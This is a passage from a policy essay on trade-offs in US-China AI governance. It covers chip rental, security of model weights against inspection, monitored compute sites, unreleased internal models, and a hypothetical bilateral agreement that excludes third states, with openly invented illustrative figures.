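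A better-written rule would let Chinese firms rent American chips instead of buying them. The United States can't recall a chip it has sold, but a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. If China could rent chips only while it kept to a slowdown, it would have a continuing reason to comply. Rhodium Group has modeled a policy of renting through large American cloud companies, under which the American advantage in computing power would fall from sevenfold in 2027 to fivefold or threefold in 2030, depending on how many chips China made itself. Strict enforcement would instead raise the advantage to twelvefold in 2027.

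Much of this conflict therefore comes from controls that offer China no way to earn their removal. But part of it comes from the chips themselves, because any computing power that China uses under an agreement would also strengthen China if the agreement failed. Beijing may also dislike a reward that Washington can switch off.

### Guarding weights and letting inspectors in

Security depends on keeping people away from a model's weights, so inspections that bring outsiders close to them can weaken it. IFP recommends both security and inspection. It wants CAISI to station staff inside frontier companies and intelligence agencies to help those companies divide up their secrets so that fewer people see each one.

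How much an inspector adds to the risk depends on who sent them. Suppose 50 employees can copy the weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 5%. Ten outside evaluators who are equally trustworthy would raise it to about 6%. If a rival government chose the ten, and each had a 5% chance of taking a copy, the total would be

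1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup> × 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.43.

These figures are invented, but they show why a company might welcome METR and refuse a Chinese ministry.

Evaluators could inspect the model without being able to copy it. They could work in a guarded room where they can question the model, retrain it and examine its internal activity, with a single slow cable to the outside. At one kilobyte per second, the cable would carry about 170 words a second, faster than anyone can read, but copying the invented model's terabyte of weights through it would take 32 years. For weights, the conflict between security and inspection therefore depends mostly on how the security rule is written. A rule that forbids outsiders to enter would block inspection, but a rule that limits how fast data can leave would not.

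Leaks are harder to prevent when evaluators also assess training methods, as Amodei wants, because nobody can stop an evaluator from remembering the methods. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan. The best available compromise may be to let domestic evaluators study the methods and let foreign evaluators only test the finished model in the guarded room. A foreign government would then know how the model behaved but would have to trust someone else's account of its training.

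### Gathering chips in a few monitored sites

Monitored sites like those in the MIRI draft would give inspectors a manageable number of buildings to watch. But an enemy would know which buildings to bomb, and whoever controlled the sites would have power over everyone who depended on the chips inside.

Iraq's nuclear program illustrates each kind of physical danger. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had declared to international inspectors. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq secretly began a crash program to build a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel, which inspectors were monitoring. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Inspection can reveal a seizure by a government, but it doesn't prevent one.

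The number of chips in one place greatly affects how useful they would be to someone who seized them. A general who seized a site with 100,000 H100s could train the hypothetical frontier model in under three months. If the same chips were spread across 6,250 clusters of 16, he would first have to find and collect them. A compromise would be to split them among ten sites of 10,000 chips each. This would require ten teams of inspectors, but anyone who captured a single site would need 2.4 years for the same training run. Slow connections between blocks of chips would make a captured site even less useful. A large collection of chips would be a target however the agreement was worded, so this part of the conflict comes from the object itself.

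Political control, by contrast, depends on who owns the chips and who may switch them off. A government that licenses every large site could withhold computing power from an opposition party, a newspaper or a university whose research it dislikes. Scher and colleagues accept that central infrastructure, monitored training and tracked researchers could help an authoritarian government. They would limit the danger by defining the new powers narrowly, publishing how officials use them and requiring several countries to share control. They again answer critics that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more.

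But if progress stalls for other reasons, computing power might stay with many owners without an agreement, in which case the agreement would cause the concentration. Concentration is also a danger between countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that American and Chinese companies dominate AI infrastructure, so controls built on it last only as long as Washington or Beijing wants them to. It advises other states to spread their infrastructure among like-minded countries so that nobody controls every layer.

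A treaty could leave chips with their present owners, guarantee access to anyone who follows the rules, and let a court review each refusal. The power to disable a site remotely needs the most care, because it would stop a general who had seized the site but could also let an official cut off a lawful customer. Requiring two governments to agree before anyone disabled a site would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response to a real seizure.

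### Keeping the strongest models inside companies

Restrictions on release keep powerful models from criminals. The US government gave a similar reason for briefly restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said the restrictions were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead*). But a developer that can't sell its best model may still use it for research, and a loss of control could start during that research.

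The gap between what a company has and what everyone else knows about can become large. McGuire estimates that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, a company that held back each model for six months would be working with models

2<sup>6/4</sup> ≈ 2.8

times as capable as the ones on sale. "Capability" is a loose quantity, so the figure is only a rough guide. IFP warns that such a gap could give a company a large economic advantage, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. Outside researchers would also have no chance to discover dangerous behavior that the company had missed.

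Current laws do little about this. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would come closer. It would require developers to explain how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential reports on those risks, and report critical incidents, including internal ones, within 72 hours.

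This conflict comes almost entirely from using release as the trigger. If developers had to pass the same safety review before using a model internally, they couldn't avoid it by keeping the model off the market. Government officials would then know about the strongest models, though the public still might not. IFP also wants companies to publish how their internal models compare with those on sale, but it would leave this voluntary. People who distrust the companies and the government equally will probably want it to be compulsory, since the comparison shows how far ahead the internal models are without helping anyone build a weapon.

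### Moving chips and talent into wider use

IFP's conditional pacing would move chips and staff out of risky automated research and put some of them toward wider use of AI. Unlike shutting down chips, this would preserve most of the benefit of AI, but some of the new customers would be attackers.

If the owner of 100,000 H100s stopped training and used them all to run the invented model, they could write 20 million tokens a second, enough for 400,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. If one copy in 10,000 worked for a criminal, there would be 40 more automated hackers working day and night. If one copy in 100 searched software for flaws on behalf of the software's owners, there would also be 4,000 more defenders. Having more defenders than hackers would not guarantee safety, because an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed. The extra software defenders also would not help against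 a biological attack.

Researchers who leave frontier training can also make existing models more dangerous. For example, an engineer can build a better tool for running many agents together without any new training run, and that tool would help a gang that stole it as well as the bank that bought it.

Still, the models would improve more slowly, so defenders would know roughly what they had to prepare for. Trading faster improvement for wider use is therefore probably good where the risk is hacking, provided that defenders get access early, and worse where the risk is biological. A drafter could account for this difference by requiring that the freed chips go first to hospitals, software maintainers and safety researchers, and that biological abilities stay behind identity checks.

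Good drafting can influence where the chips go, but it can't separate the two kinds of use because the same chip serves both. Only a quota that took the chips out of service would prevent the extra access, and it would also take them away from the hospitals.

### Which aim should give way?

Scher and colleagues put loss of control first. They accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, reveal some secrets and strengthen governments, because they think these are all better than a race to superintelligence. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, takes a less drastic position, but it also wanted Washington to use the September dialogue to discuss loss of control and ways to pace the frontier, despite the lack of trust between the United States and China. People with this view can reasonably offer China chips, as long as inspectors monitor the chips.

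McGuire puts national advantage first, at least until China has changed its attitude. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that computing power was likely to decide the competition with China and that export controls were helping to keep Chinese chips behind. On this view, trading chips for a promise gives up the strongest American asset for something Beijing can take back. The same view supports strong security for model weights and allowing only domestic inspectors, and it gives little reason to object if the best models stay inside American companies.

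For those who fear concentrated power, that last outcome may be the worst. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it offers to manage. Someone with his concerns would look most closely at monitored sites and unreleased models. They might accept some extra misuse so that ordinary people and smaller countries could keep using AI without permission from a few firms.

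These groups could agree on some rules. If companies had to report their internal use of powerful models, people worried about loss of control would get an early warning, national security officials would learn what their country's companies have, and critics of those companies would learn more about them if the government published part of the reports. The groups have no similar basis for agreeing on whether to supply China with chips. Washington and Beijing would have to decide that question directly in any agreement.

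### A US-China agreement that excludes third states

Suppose the United States and China decide to slow the race between them and to keep advanced AI from everyone else. They freeze training runs at today's size. They also agree that neither will use more than 2 million H100-equivalents, to slow the experiments that make training more efficient, and that neither will supply chips to anyone outside the agreement. At signing, the United States has 6 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million. These totals are invented, but their ratio matches the sixfold advantage that Rhodium Group projects for 2027 without stricter enforcement.

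The American quota immediately leaves 4 million chips without a permitted use. At about $31,000 each, they are worth some $125 billion, and their owners will want to sell them. The quota is meant to slow the race, but it gives owners a reason to sell chips outside the United States, while the ban on supplying non-parties leaves almost nowhere to send them.

China could fill its quota by buying a million American chips. American officials who put national advantage first would hate this, because the United States would be giving up its lead to secure the agreement. But the sale would also help keep chips from third states. If China had to make the million chips itself, it would build more factories, which could later supply countries outside the agreement. The United States might therefore have to sell Nvidia's products to China and ask it to limit Huawei's expansion, which is nearly the opposite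 of current American policy. China would be unlikely to accept without a firm promise of supply, given how hard it has worked to stop depending on American chips.

Three million chips would remain. If 1% ended up in a non-party, the non-party would have 30,000 chips, enough to train the hypothetical frontier model in about ten months. The two governments could pay the owners and destroy the chips, or keep them in monitored sites where slow cables prevented joint training and inspectors checked that they served only outside customers. The second option wastes much less and gives the parties something to offer third states, but a party that broke the agreement could reconnect the chips.

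The two aims also require counting chips differently. Take a chip in a Malaysian data center that a Singaporean company owns and a Chinese developer rents. To slow the race, the agreement must count it against China's quota, or Chinese developers will rent more abroad. To exclude third states, the agreement must treat it as a chip in Malaysia, whose government could seize it or find another tenant. American policy has so far treated such sites mainly as a channel to China. Rhodium Group reports that on November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company it had been investigating, on its trade blacklist with six other Southeast Asian entities. Under the agreement, however, China would be the partner and Malaysia the outsider. To serve both aims, the rule would have to attribute the chip to whoever uses it and also require the host country to admit inspectors. The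 parties could solve this drafting problem by recording both the user and the location in one register.

States outside the agreement would then ask what they gain by joining. If each new member received its own quota of 100,000 chips, 20 new members would add 2 million chips to the total, and each member could train the frontier model in under three months. Scher and colleagues suggest offering new members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses instead. For example, Malaysian hospitals and companies could use models running on the surplus American chips, without Malaysia acquiring the means to train a frontier model.

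Many governments would hesitate to rely on two powers that could cut them off. Some would buy whatever chips they could on the gray market, which Chatham House says already runs through third countries. The parties could make this less tempting by promising that neither power could suspend a compliant member's service on its own, and by placing some of the monitored sites in other countries. Each site abroad would make the promise more believable, but it would also put more chips within reach of a government that might seize them.

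The parties could also delay the quotas. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that they agree on when to slow down instead of how fast to go. They would choose warning signs, such as a sharp rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, and slow specified work when the signs appeared. The ban on supplying third states could start at once, and the United States would not have to give up 4 million chips before anyone saw the danger. But both countries would keep buying chips until the signs appeared. They would then have even more chips to dispose of and less time to decide where the chips should go, so they would need to make that decision before signing.
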